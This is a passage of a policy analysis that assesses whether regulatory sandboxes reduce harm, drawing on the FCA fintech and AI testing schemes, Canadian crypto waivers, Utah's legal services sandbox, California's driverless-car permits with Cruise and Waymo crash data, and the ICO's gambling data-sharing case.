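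Investors will not always check whether a firm cheats its customers, because they care about harm only as far as the firm will have to pay for it. High fees that customers don't notice make a lender more attractive to investors. An investor may also sell years before a bad pension product comes to light.

Survival is a worse measure because it can count a reduction in harm as a failure. If a firm learns from its test that its product confuses elderly customers and closes, the sandbox has reduced harm, yet the firm would be counted as a failure and a rival that ignored the same warning and stayed in business as a success. Patents record that an idea is new, and people know least about the dangers of new products.

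Extra funding can increase harm by helping a firm reach more customers. If a firm harms 5 in every 1,000 customers, and admission to a sandbox helps it raise enough money to reach 15,000 customers instead of 10,000, it will harm 75 people instead of 50. The sandbox would have to cut the firm's rate of harm by a third to keep the number of victims level. The extra funding could still reduce harm overall if the additional 5,000 customers would otherwise have used something worse, so a study of harm would also have to find that out.

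### A study that could count harm

The timing method that worked for funding will not work here because most start-ups have no customers before they enter the sandbox, and so no earlier complaint rate for comparison.

A better study would compare firms that were narrowly accepted with firms that were narrowly rejected. According to Goo and Heo, the FCA had received 375 applications and accepted 118 by the fifth batch, so the rejected group is large. Many of those firms were far from ready, but some must have been borderline. If the FCA's panel scored every application, firms just above the cutoff would differ little from firms just below it, except that the accepted firms got a case officer and a test plan. Researchers could then follow both groups for perhaps five years after the decision.

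Supervised firms log more of their own problems, so researchers would need to count harm from outside sources, such as cases that the financial ombudsman upheld, claims on the compensation scheme and money missing after insolvencies. They would also need each firm's number of customers and data on firms that never launched. Without those firms, they would miss any harm the sandbox caused by helping weak firms reach the market.

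The main difficulty is finding enough firms. Suppose borderline firms receive an average of 5 upheld complaints per thousand customers, with a standard deviation of about 5 between firms. With 20 firms on each side of the line, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the sandbox cut complaints by almost 90%. With 100 on each side, a cut of about 40% would be enough. More customers per firm would hardly help, since most of the noise comes from differences between firms. No single regulator is likely to have 100 borderline rejections, so several would have to score applications in the same way and pool their records.

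A cheaper study could repeat Tran's comparison of American states with complaints instead of start-ups as the outcome. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has for years published complaints by state and by product. These would include complaints about imitators as well as sandbox firms. But with ten adopting states and few firms in each sandbox, the study could detect only a large change. It would also have to focus on the products that sandbox firms sold, because complaints about ordinary credit cards and mortgages would far outnumber the rest.

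## Case studies of consumer protection in fintech sandboxes

No study has yet counted complaints, so the evidence on customers comes from accounts of individual schemes. Regulators wrote most of these accounts about their own sandboxes, and a few outsiders have examined the record. The accounts describe the safeguards well but are weaker on the changes firms made, and they almost never report how many customers lost money.

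### The FCA's first year

In October 2017 the FCA reviewed the first two rounds of its sandbox. FCA staff had imposed exposure caps and safeguards such as refund guarantees, and had checked each firm's technology and resistance to cyber attack. Some firms also had specialists try to break into their systems.

In the review, the FCA then judged the sandbox against its four aims. For access to finance, it measured an outcome, finding that at least 40% of the firms that finished a test in the first round raised money during it or afterwards. For consumer protection, it listed three signs of success. Every test had kept to the standard safeguards, FCA staff had worked with firms on extra ones, and one firm had used its exit plan. These signs describe what the FCA and the firms did, not what happened to customers.

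Better figures probably existed. In one test, an experienced debt adviser sat in while customers received automated advice. The adviser could correct a recommendation before the customer got it, and the firm could then correct the algorithm. The share of recommendations that the adviser changed directly measures the harm that the safeguard prevented. If the adviser had changed 10 out of 200, 10 people would have avoided bad advice, and an unsupervised launch to 20,000 people would have given bad advice to about 1,000. A fall in that share during the test would suggest that the corrections to the algorithm were working. The FCA did not publish this share or any figure for refunds on lost money transfers.

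About a third of the firms that tested in the first round significantly changed their business model before a wider launch. Since 41 firms tested across both rounds, that is probably six or seven firms. The FCA did not break the changes down by motive, and many seem to have been commercial. For example, the firm that promised to sell customers' houses within 90 days tried several prices and settled on one that gave customers better value. The new price had little to do with the danger that the firm could not fund the loans it had promised to customers whose houses did not sell, which the FCA dealt with by demanding extra capital.

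Ordinary insurance law forced one of the clearest protective changes. Some start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance during their sandbox tests but could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer. They instead acted as intermediaries for established insurers, which had enough capital to cover customers' claims. A more lenient sandbox might have waived the requirements and left customers relying on a start-up's limited funds.

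The FCA also learned things from the tests that it could not easily have learned from an application form. One firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer arrived within an hour, and by the firm's own comparison it was 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. But across several such tests, staff saw that swings in the currency's value, unpredictable transaction times and a shortage of exchanges limited how well the method worked. Firms could plan for these problems before a full launch, but the FCA could not yet know whether they did.

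About 90% of the firms that finished a test in the first round of the FCA's sandbox moved towards a wider launch. The rate could be high because the FCA picked good firms or because the tests rarely stopped anybody. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if the FCA published the problems each test found and said which it considered serious enough to delay a launch.

### Later reviews and AI Live Testing

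The FCA's later reporting has the same gap. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights* (2026), 194 firms applied to the sandbox or a related advice service, Innovation Pathways, in 2025. The sandbox received about half of these applications and accepted 13% of those it received, or roughly a dozen firms, compared with about a third in its first two rounds. Demand has kept rising, with 142 sandbox applications in the 2025/26 financial year, up from 52 the year before (FCA, *Theme 4*, 2026).

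About 87% of applicants to the two services were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and 76% of the proposals had a retail element. Customers of tiny firms that sell to the public are the ones who most need a working compensation arrangement.

The FCA illustrates its results with short case studies. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer, first approached the FCA in 2019, tested in the sandbox in 2022–23 and won another place in it in 2026. The FCA reports that Amplifi later raised about £2.7 million, but not how many more customers understood what they were signing. Count Finance tested fully automated investment advice, focusing on the accuracy of its algorithm and on its internal controls. The FCA reports that the firm refined its approach and that staff could explore the risks, but it does not say how accurate the algorithm was or what the risks were.

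The FCA's newest scheme, AI Live Testing, gives firms technical help while they try AI systems in the market. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms and promised a public evaluation. The first group started in October 2025 and included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) announced that eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Advai, a specialist company, helps the firms with risk management and live monitoring. The products include support for investors, credit score information and "agentic payments", in which an AI agent makes payments for a customer. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that real customers take part.

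Unlike in the original sandbox, many of this scheme's participants are large, licensed banks that could launch without the FCA's help, so the scheme can hardly expose their customers to products the law would otherwise have kept from them. It can help detect faults earlier, and perhaps provide lessons for other firms. The FCA does not plan to turn those lessons into regulation. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, promised "no new rules", according to the law firm CMS's *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation/AI Live Testing* (2026). The FCA said it would instead publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The evaluation of the tests is due in the first quarter of 2027. It will be useful for judging harm if it includes the rate of wrong recommendations or mistaken payments, and how often staff had to step in.

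The FCA also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox", which accepted 23 of 132 applicants in its first round. Firms use its shared datasets and powerful computers to develop AI products. Faults that appear there do not harm customers, but the firms learn nothing about how customers behave.

### Canada's crypto platforms

Canada has a longer record of what happens after a sandbox test is supposed to end. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines how Canadian securities regulators dealt with online platforms for buying, selling and storing cryptocurrency. Broad prohibitions in securities law already covered these platforms, so they needed exemptions to operate legally. The regulators granted them through their sandbox, using an existing power to waive or modify rules for a single firm.

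Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the most serious danger to customers, that a platform's managers will steal their money and coins or fail to keep them safe. He cites the collapses of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform, in 2019 and FTX in 2022 as examples of this danger. His assessment is probably the best evidence that a financial sandbox has protected customers, but it is a law professor's judgment, and nobody has compared losses on supervised and unsupervised platforms.

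Customers outside the scheme did not get this protection. In its lessons from QuadrigaCX, the Ontario Securities Commission warned investors that many platforms had not registered and that these platforms claimed they did not have to. Allen expects a sandbox to miss firms like these.

Sarro mainly criticizes the regulators for acting late. A sandbox is supposed to help them spot new dangers early. Instead, they tended to act when a danger resembled one they knew from ordinary securities firms, such as a firm stealing the assets it holds for customers, or when customers had suffered so much harm that the public noticed the regulators' inaction.

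The events of 2023 fit the second pattern. After FTX collapsed, the regulators required platforms still waiting for registration to sign stricter undertakings. *Crypto-Asset Trading Platforms React to Increased Scrutiny and New Guidance* (Bozzato and Pardoe, 2023) reports that several had done so by April 12. The timing does not prove that FTX was the cause. The law firm WeirFoulds noted that the official notices issued after the bankruptcy did not mention it, but found it hard to believe that the authorities weren't watching closely.

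The sandbox terms also remained in force after the sandbox ended. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were still operating under individual waivers, some on different terms from others, and the regulators had not publicly explained the differences. Outside crypto, the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions* (2023) lists an October 2016 decision for AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups. The regulators amended it in 2018, 2019 and January 2023, more than six years after the original decision, although the trial was meant to be temporary.

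The regulators did not always enforce the written terms of the waivers. They suggested in public statements that those terms barred trading in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar. Yet they tolerated this trading on the platforms during 2023 and 2024. A study that coded the waivers as written would therefore have overstated how well the sandbox protected customers.

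Long waivers can help protect customers because a platform under a waiver still has conditions to meet, and the regulator can tighten them. A firm that "graduates" may lose its case officer and its exposure cap on the same day. Ontario's regulator followed up with a review of six platforms, published in December 2024, which covered how they assess whether an account suits a customer and whether they apply limits on clients' investments, according to the law firm Cassels' *Crypto Trading Platforms, Don't Sweep This Aside* (2025). The drawbacks of long waivers are that customers of two similar platforms may have different protection without knowing it, and that the regulator never has to decide what the general rule should be.

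Sarro recommends that sandbox designers decide in advance how they will monitor products after the test and when a general rule must replace individual waivers. He would also drop innovation as a separate goal and use sandboxes to test new ways of achieving what the existing rules are for, including protecting customers. To succeed, a crypto platform would then have to show that its way of storing coins keeps them as safe as the ordinary rules would, whereas under an innovation goal it succeeds by staying in business.

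### What regulators found it cost

Supervision this close takes staff, which strengthens the case for an advice office. The UN special advocate (UNSGSA) and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) found such an office sufficient for most questions. Their 2019 report, *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech*, explains that it is cheaper because it usually needs no change in the law, and a regulator can start with office hours or an email address and add case officers if demand grows.

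The FCA's recent records support the finding. In 2025, firms commonly asked its staff whether they needed a licence, whether a product counted as advice or guidance, and which payment rules applied. The FCA can answer these questions without a test involving customers. moneyGPS, an Australian company, asked the advice service whether its digital guidance tool would need permission in Britain, then refined the product and decided to enter the market through partners. The debt adviser, however, needed real cases to correct an algorithm.

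Most regulators whom UNSGSA and CCAF interviewed had underestimated the expense of a sandbox. *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* (2019) reports a joint survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a group that works on financial services for poor people. According to the survey's slide deck, CGAP and World Bank's *CGAP-World Bank* (2019), the researchers approached 62 regulators and received 31 responses, 27 of them complete, from 28 countries. Because half the regulators are missing, the survey cannot give a reliable average cost, but it does show the scale. A sandbox that cost $1 million and tested ten firms would cost $100,000 per firm, and the same staff could have been inspecting firms that already have many more customers.

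The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) says that one team will probably not have all the expertise to judge applications and support tests. Some countries with almost no fintech firms opened sandboxes, and few companies applied. Most sandboxes have some consumer protections, but the measures and the staff available to enforce them vary widely. Tests last from two weeks to two years. Two weeks might be enough to show that a payment app works, but it is probably too short to show that a loan is affordable.

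### A sandbox across borders

A fintech product tested by one regulator can quickly spread to other countries, so several regulators tried to run joint tests through the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN). Their 2019 pilot involved 17 regulators and attracted 44 applications. Eight firms drew up test plans, but none of the plans satisfied every regulator involved, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

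For the next round, which opened in October 2020, the network introduced a single application form and gave each firm a lead regulator. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) reports that the 23 participating regulators received 38 applications, nine firms passed the assessment, and two ran a test. The other seven withdrew or could not agree a test plan.

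The main obstacle was that a firm had to meet the entry criteria of every regulator it applied to, and these varied widely. For example, only some regulators accepted unlicensed firms. Some firms applied to more than a dozen regulators without preparing properly for any, or expected the regulators to find them a local partner. The lead regulators did most of the work, and the regulators ran short of IT experts and data analysts during the tests.

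Neither test involved a consumer product. Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, tested software that searches company disclosures for signs of fraud or crisis. Four Canadian provinces supervised the test, so it crossed provincial borders but no national ones. A Polish company, BR-AG, tested a reporting template for sustainability risks with the central bank of Lithuania and regulators from the Gulf, Kazakhstan and Bermuda. Both tests involved business tools partly because many of the countries do not require a licence for companies that sell compliance and reporting tools. Consumer products, which could do the most harm across borders, were the hardest to admit. Allen notes that there had been no further round by 2025.

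The regulators had not decided in enough detail beforehand how they would judge success. While testing Bedrock's product, they found that it needed to become a tool for supervisors, and they set new measures to match. Changing the test's purpose halfway made it more useful to the regulators, but it also meant the test could not show whether the original product was safe.

### Where rules changed

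Regulators justify the cost of sandboxes mainly by what they learn from them. In 2017 the FCA said that it could share insights from the tests across the organisation to inform supervision and policy. In its *10 Year Anniversary*, it proudly reports that more than 95 other regulators have copied the scheme. That figure measures the scheme's popularity, but showing that regulators have used what they learned requires tracing a specific rule back to a test.

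In examples collected by 2020, the World Bank presents Kenya as a country that used the sandbox approach to adopt new regulations. Thailand's central bank ran a themed round on QR code payments, and Malaysia's ran one on electronic identity checks for customers. Both rounds seem to have been mainly about making new services possible. A common standard for QR codes may well prevent some fraud, but showing that would require separate evidence.

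One of the better-documented changes came from questions that firms brought to the Dutch financial markets authority's advice office, not from a sandbox. By August 2018, those questions had led the authority to change its interpretation of some rules and issue clearer guidance on others, according to its interview with UNSGSA and CCAF. In Canada, the regulators tightened the undertakings in 2023 after a widely reported collapse.

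The World Bank found early evidence that sandboxes can lead to new rules, but some policymakers it interviewed thought the open conversation between regulators and firms was responsible. If they are right, live tests add little to the uptake of new rules, and an advice office would work as well. The World Bank still considers sandboxes useful when a regulator needs evidence before it can write a rule or has to build agreement on a disputed one.

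Allen also doubts that the lessons regulators draw from sandboxes are sound, because regulators hear mainly from firms they have chosen and want to succeed. The Canadian record only partly supports her view. Regulators imposed custody protections that the platforms might not have chosen, so the platforms had hardly captured them on the most important risk. The regulators were slower to address unfamiliar risks, but a regulator without a sandbox might have been slower still, and Sarro's study does not include one for comparison.

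Britain may soon provide clearer evidence of whether sandbox tests shape consumer protections. The FCA has put a group of stablecoin firms through its sandbox together, ahead of a new regime for crypto firms, and wants to run more group tests to compare how a proposed policy works in practice. If it publishes the problems found in the stablecoin tests alongside the final rules, outsiders will be able to check which protections came from the tests and which the FCA would have written anyway.

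## Trials that counted harm: legal services in Utah and driverless cars in California

Utah's trial of new legal services and California's driverless car testing scheme have produced both a count of harms and a measure of how much people used the product, which the fintech sandboxes lack. Utah's regulators count complaints about the new services. Companies that test driverless cars in California must report their crashes, and one of them also publishes its mileage. These figures give a rate of harm to compare with the rate for ordinary lawyers or human drivers, where that is known. But the comparison doesn't show whether the scheme reduced harm. A well-built car would crash less than human drivers even under a useless permit system, and a good permit system could make a bad car less dangerous without making it safer than a human driver.

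### How Utah's legal sandbox works

Almost everywhere in the United States, only lawyers may give legal advice or own a law firm. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, began to waive these rules for selected companies. The scheme, which is separate from Utah's later pilot of AI prescriptions, runs until 2027. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) describes the scheme's rules in detail.

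A company can apply if it has owners who are not lawyers, shares its fees with non-lawyers, or wants non-lawyers or software to give legal advice. Ordinary law firms cannot join, nor can a company in which a disbarred or suspended lawyer owns more than 10%. A committee of volunteers reviews each application, and the court makes the final decision. By January 2024 the sandbox had received 105 applications, 51 companies held an authorisation, and 33 had reported data on their services.

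Utah's regulators look for three harms: a client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fails to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary or unsuitable service. The 2019 policy paper that inspired the sandbox also listed overpaying and never seeking legal help, but Utah does not count either.

Utah's sandbox sorts companies by how much a lawyer is involved. In the low tier, lawyers do the legal work, but non-lawyers may own the company or share its fees. In the moderate tier, a non-lawyer or a computer program provides the service, and a Utah lawyer oversees its development and checks its quality. In the high tier, lawyers have little or no involvement, and companies must pass an assessment by two independent lawyers before they launch. The regulators first called these tiers risk levels, but renamed them "innovation" levels because the word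 "risk" sounded negative.

Low-tier companies report every three months and the others every month. For each service, they record the dates, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. After a year of satisfactory progress, a company that has completed a minimum number of services can get an annual licence and report only twice a year.

The sandbox office can also audit a company's work. The company gathers 20 case files and removes the clients' names, and two lawyers who know the field review them independently. Every high-tier company must have an audit, but a moderate-tier company needs one only if the court asks, for example after a complaint. If an investigation confirms harm, the regulators can let the company fix the problem, suspend its services or remove it from the sandbox.

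### Fourteen complaints in 76,216 services

By January 2024, the companies had provided 76,216 services. Clients had made 14 complaints to the sandbox office, 9 of which concerned one of the three defined harms. In three audits, all of moderate-tier companies, auditors found no material or substantial harm and rated the services satisfactory or better.

Some of the published rates are wrong. Nine complaints in 76,216 services is 1 in 8,468, as Cornett and colleagues report, but that is about 0.012%, not "less than 0.01%". They also report 1 complaint of any kind for every 4,011 services, which would mean 19 complaints, while 14 complaints would be 1 in 5,444. Both rates come from the sandbox office's January 2024 report, so the error may have started there. The rate is tiny either way, but the gap between 14 and 19 is a reason to check the original records.

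The larger problem is that many harmed clients never complain. For most of the first 18 months with data, the most common service was end-of-life planning, which includes wills. People often discover a mistake in a will only after the client has died. Immigration was the second most common service by August 2023, and immigrants who are unsure of their legal status may avoid contacting a state office. If only one harmed client in ten complained, the nine complaints would represent 90 harms, or 1 in every 850 services. The rate per client would be higher, because one client can use several services. However, a complaint is only an allegation, and Cornett and colleagues do not report how many of the nine the office confirmed.

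The audits are weaker evidence than they seem. The three audits covered 20 files each, 60 in total. By the rule of thumb for trials that find no harm, 60 clean files are compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 5%, or some 3,800 of the 76,216 services. That calculation assumes a random sample, but the companies gathered the files. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since a complaint can trigger an audit and the audited companies may have been worse than average.

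The Utah Supreme Court accepted criticism that waiting for complaints was too passive. Since March 2023, companies have had to ask every client how likely they are to recommend the service, along with an open question such as how it helped them, but neither question is about what went wrong.

### Safer than an ordinary lawyer?

One of the sandbox's founding principles is that regulators should compare a new service's risk with that of the legal help people can already get. They cannot, because nobody systematically collects comparable data on ordinary lawyers. A rate of 1 complaint in 8,468 services might be better or worse than a typical law firm's.

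Some clients would probably have had no legal help without the sandbox. Its leaders believe that it reaches such people, and even a mediocre adviser might leave them better off. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* estimates that the scheme produced $1.17 to $1.71 of social value for each dollar invested in its first three years. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, employs the three evaluators and published the 2019 policy paper on which Utah based its sandbox, so it is evaluating a version of its own idea. The evaluation is, however, open about its missing data.

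The evidence that the sandbox itself made services safer is weaker. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered about 79% of the services. Most clients therefore got help from the same kind of professional as before, in a company with different owners or a different way of sharing fees. No high-tier company served a client, though Cornett and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the court authorised one that withdrew before launch or authorised none. The complaint count therefore provides no evidence about software that gives legal advice without a lawyer, which is probably the case regulators most need to understand.

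Lawyer oversight in the moderate tier may well have prevented mistakes. To show this, the sandbox office would need to publish how often the overseeing lawyers corrected something, just as the FCA could have published how often its debt adviser changed a recommendation. Cornett and colleagues also do not trace any change in a company's service to an audit or a complaint.

The court has changed the scheme, though often to save staff time. In September 2024 it required companies to show that they would reach underserved people in Utah and ordered those that could not to leave, explaining that low-tier companies were taking up too much of the office's time. It also excluded for-profit immigration services. Companies still cannot graduate from the sandbox to a permanent licence. Some of the sandbox's leaders worried that companies were presenting their authorisation as a court endorsement, and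 until September 2024 companies had to display an official badge.

The office also publishes less than it used to. Its last detailed monthly report covered January 2024, and it removed the whole series from its website in early 2025. It has since resumed publishing monthly figures, but with fewer data points and no archive. When a company leaves the sandbox, the office takes down the documents that describe what the company was allowed to do. The companies that withdrew or that the court removed will therefore be the hardest to study, and these may include the most harmful ones.

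### California's driverless-car permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver who can take control, then with nobody at the wheel. After that, it can apply for a deployment permit.

California approved new rules in April 2026. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), robotaxi companies need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules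 do not change the commission's requirements.

Fifty thousand miles is not enough to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car as dangerous as the average human driver has an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car ten times as dangerous has a 15% chance. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause a serious injury or death, and a car ten times as dangerous would have a 90% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without such a crash.

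The mileage requirement is therefore enough to detect only very unsafe cars. For the others, the DMV has to rely on the safety case, on near misses and minor crashes, and on its power to revoke a permit.

### Why the DMV suspended Cruise

In 2023 General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. The city had asked the Public Utilities Commission to let companies expand only in increments and only after meeting safety requirements, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). The commission allowed unlimited expansion instead.

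According to the California DMV's (2023) suspension order, a car hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near 5th and Market Streets at about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Its reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public (CBS News, *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*) and that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision (KQED, *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*). Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect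 returned the company to the first stage.

The DMV could make this decision without a crash rate. A regulator can learn almost nothing about how often crashes happen from a single crash, but can learn that the design has a fault. A car that moves off with a person underneath it might do the same after any similar collision. The detection arithmetic leaves out this advantage of staged deployment because it only counts harms.

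The case also exposed a weakness in oversight, because regulators depend heavily on the company for information about a crash. A company that fears losing its permit has a reason to withhold that information. The first car had a human driver, and the crash might have looked like bad luck for Cruise if nobody had learned what happened after its car stopped. Three weeks passed between the collision and the suspension.

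### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 149.5 million in California. In an analysis announced that September, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 183 instead of 1,024. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

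| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. For the human crash rate, it used police records from the same areas and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raised that rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

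A fairer comparison might leave out drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles drunk people drive. In a study it cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap. The analysis covers only surface streets in places with little snow, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

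*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. During those years companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS therefore reviewed the reports from every driverless-car company and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

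Choosing which crashes to keep involved judgment, but the conclusion is fairly robust. Even if as many Waymo crashes had been wrongly excluded as were kept, the rate would still be about 36% below the human rate. The results for individual cities are less stable. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's 90%, probably in part because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, according to TechSpot.

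Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Nobody can make the same calculation for other companies, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars that people would have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage. The records are therefore not enough to determine whether Cruise, which the DMV suspended, crashed more often than Waymo, which it allowed to keep operating.

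### Did the permits make the cars safer?

Waymo's good record does not show that California's permits improved its cars. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before San Francisco, and Arizona, Texas and Georgia had no comparable series of permits for most of the period. The crash figures in the table do not clearly favour California or the other states. Waymo's cars had about 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the two Californian areas and about 77% fewer in the other three, but their own injury crash rate was higher in California, at about 0.75 per million miles against 0.57 elsewhere.

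It is also a weak test because Waymo uses much the same technology everywhere. If California's requirements led Waymo to fix a fault, passengers in Phoenix benefited too, and California may have benefited from what Waymo learned in Arizona. To separate these effects, researchers would need dated records of software changes and the reasons for them.

Permits can also lead to deaths and injuries if they delay a safe product. On Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about 3.1 injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people, so a permit requirement that held back 10 million such miles would have led to about 31 more injury crashes. This supports Gans's argument for faster adoption, but only in hindsight, because the DMV could not have known in advance which company would be safe. The same requirement would also have held back a dangerous competitor.

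The suspension of Cruise is the clearest case of the permits protecting the public, because it took cars the DMV considered unsafe off the road within weeks. The number of injuries it prevented is unknown, and depends on how often Cruise's cars crashed per mile and whether their passengers switched to Waymo, a human driver or the bus.

The DMV says its 2026 rules strengthen oversight and enforcement (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)), and Covington expects more rigorous reporting. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warns that the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The most useful addition would be every company's driverless mileage, published by month and software version alongside its crashes. Researchers could then see whether crash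 rates fell after the DMV imposed a condition, and whether companies that moved through the stages faster had higher crash rates.

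## Exit reports and reviews of privacy sandboxes

Utah and California count harms, but they publish little about which products changed because of their schemes. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes an exit report on each organisation that leaves its sandbox, and the best of these include dated drafts and the advice given between them. But the ICO's own reviews of the scheme contain no count of harms.

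### Advice without a waiver

The ICO's sandbox opened for applications in March 2019. It is free and takes products that use personal data in a new way, offer a public benefit and raise a hard question of data protection law. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), 65 organisations applied to the first round and ten got in.

Under the ICO's terms, a sandbox product must be new or about to grow a great deal, and it can use real people's data only for pilots, tests and demonstrations. Participants have up to a month to agree a plan, which must include a way to close the project at any point with little harm to the people whose data it uses. ICO staff then read their documents, hold workshops and send opinions called "steers". Participants don't have to follow this advice, and the ICO warns that it is not an audit and won't identify every risk.

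Participants do have to obey the law. If one breaks it by accident, the ICO promises to talk to them before acting, and will probably take no action if they looked for risks, reported the breach at once, followed its advice, stopped using the data and dealt with its concerns. This protection is limited, but it gives participants a reason to follow advice that is formally optional.

The terms also try to keep people from taking admission to the sandbox as a sign of safety. Participants need written consent to tell customers or the press that they are in the sandbox, and may never suggest that the ICO has approved the product. They can still gain some credibility from taking part. When Our Future Health (2023), a medical research programme, announced its exit report, it quoted the ICO's encouraging remarks about how the programme vets researchers.

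### The gambling operators' shared record

When a betting site closes someone's account because of a gambling problem, that person can carry on betting at another site. In 2020 a House of Lords committee asked the ICO to help remove what the industry saw as legal obstacles to sharing data about such customers. The ICO first worked through the law with the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator. In February 2022 the industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, entered the sandbox with six operators to design a working system for sharing the data.

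The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) describes a data-sharing scheme for gambling operators. If a customer told one operator about a serious gambling problem, that operator would close the account and send the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number to the others. They would look for a match and close any accounts the customer held with them.

The operators argued that the list was not health data, since people could end up on it for reasons other than health. ICO staff disagreed because operators would list only people they had judged unable to control their gambling, which doctors recognise as a mental health condition. Staff concluded that the list needed the stricter protection that the law gives to health data. They also found the first data protection impact assessment too theoretical, the rules on how long to keep the data unclear, and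 the privacy notice too vague about why operators might share someone's data and what could happen as a result.

In the impact assessment of April 14, 2022, seven kinds of customer statement could trigger the shared ban. By the October 10 version, the operators had cut these to five, dropping financial difficulty caused by gambling, and harm to work, study or family life. A study of design changes needs a pair of dated plans like this, but the ICO doesn't explain why the operators dropped the two triggers. Its advice is a plausible cause, because in May it had asked them to think harder about collecting no more data than necessary.

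This could reduce or increase harm. Betting companies will share fewer people's sensitive information with each other. But someone who tells one site that gambling has put them in debt will no longer be banned from the others, and they may badly need that ban. A privacy regulator will naturally notice the first effect more than the second.

The second part of the plan was a live test with real customers' data, supervised by the ICO. The ICO ended the project in November 2022, before the test began, partly because the operators still had risks to fix and partly to free staff for other work. It told the operators that they could run the test themselves once they had fixed the problems. They later said they had fixed them, and the ICO noted that it had not checked. The trial began in February 2023 with four of the largest gambling businesses (announcement quoted in SBC News, 2023), less than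 three months after the ICO sent its last comments. The operators had meanwhile lengthened the ban from two years to five, which the ICO did not review either. Any count of wrongly matched customers, or of problem gamblers whom the system stopped, would therefore have to come from outside the sandbox.

### Changing the legal basis, changing the product

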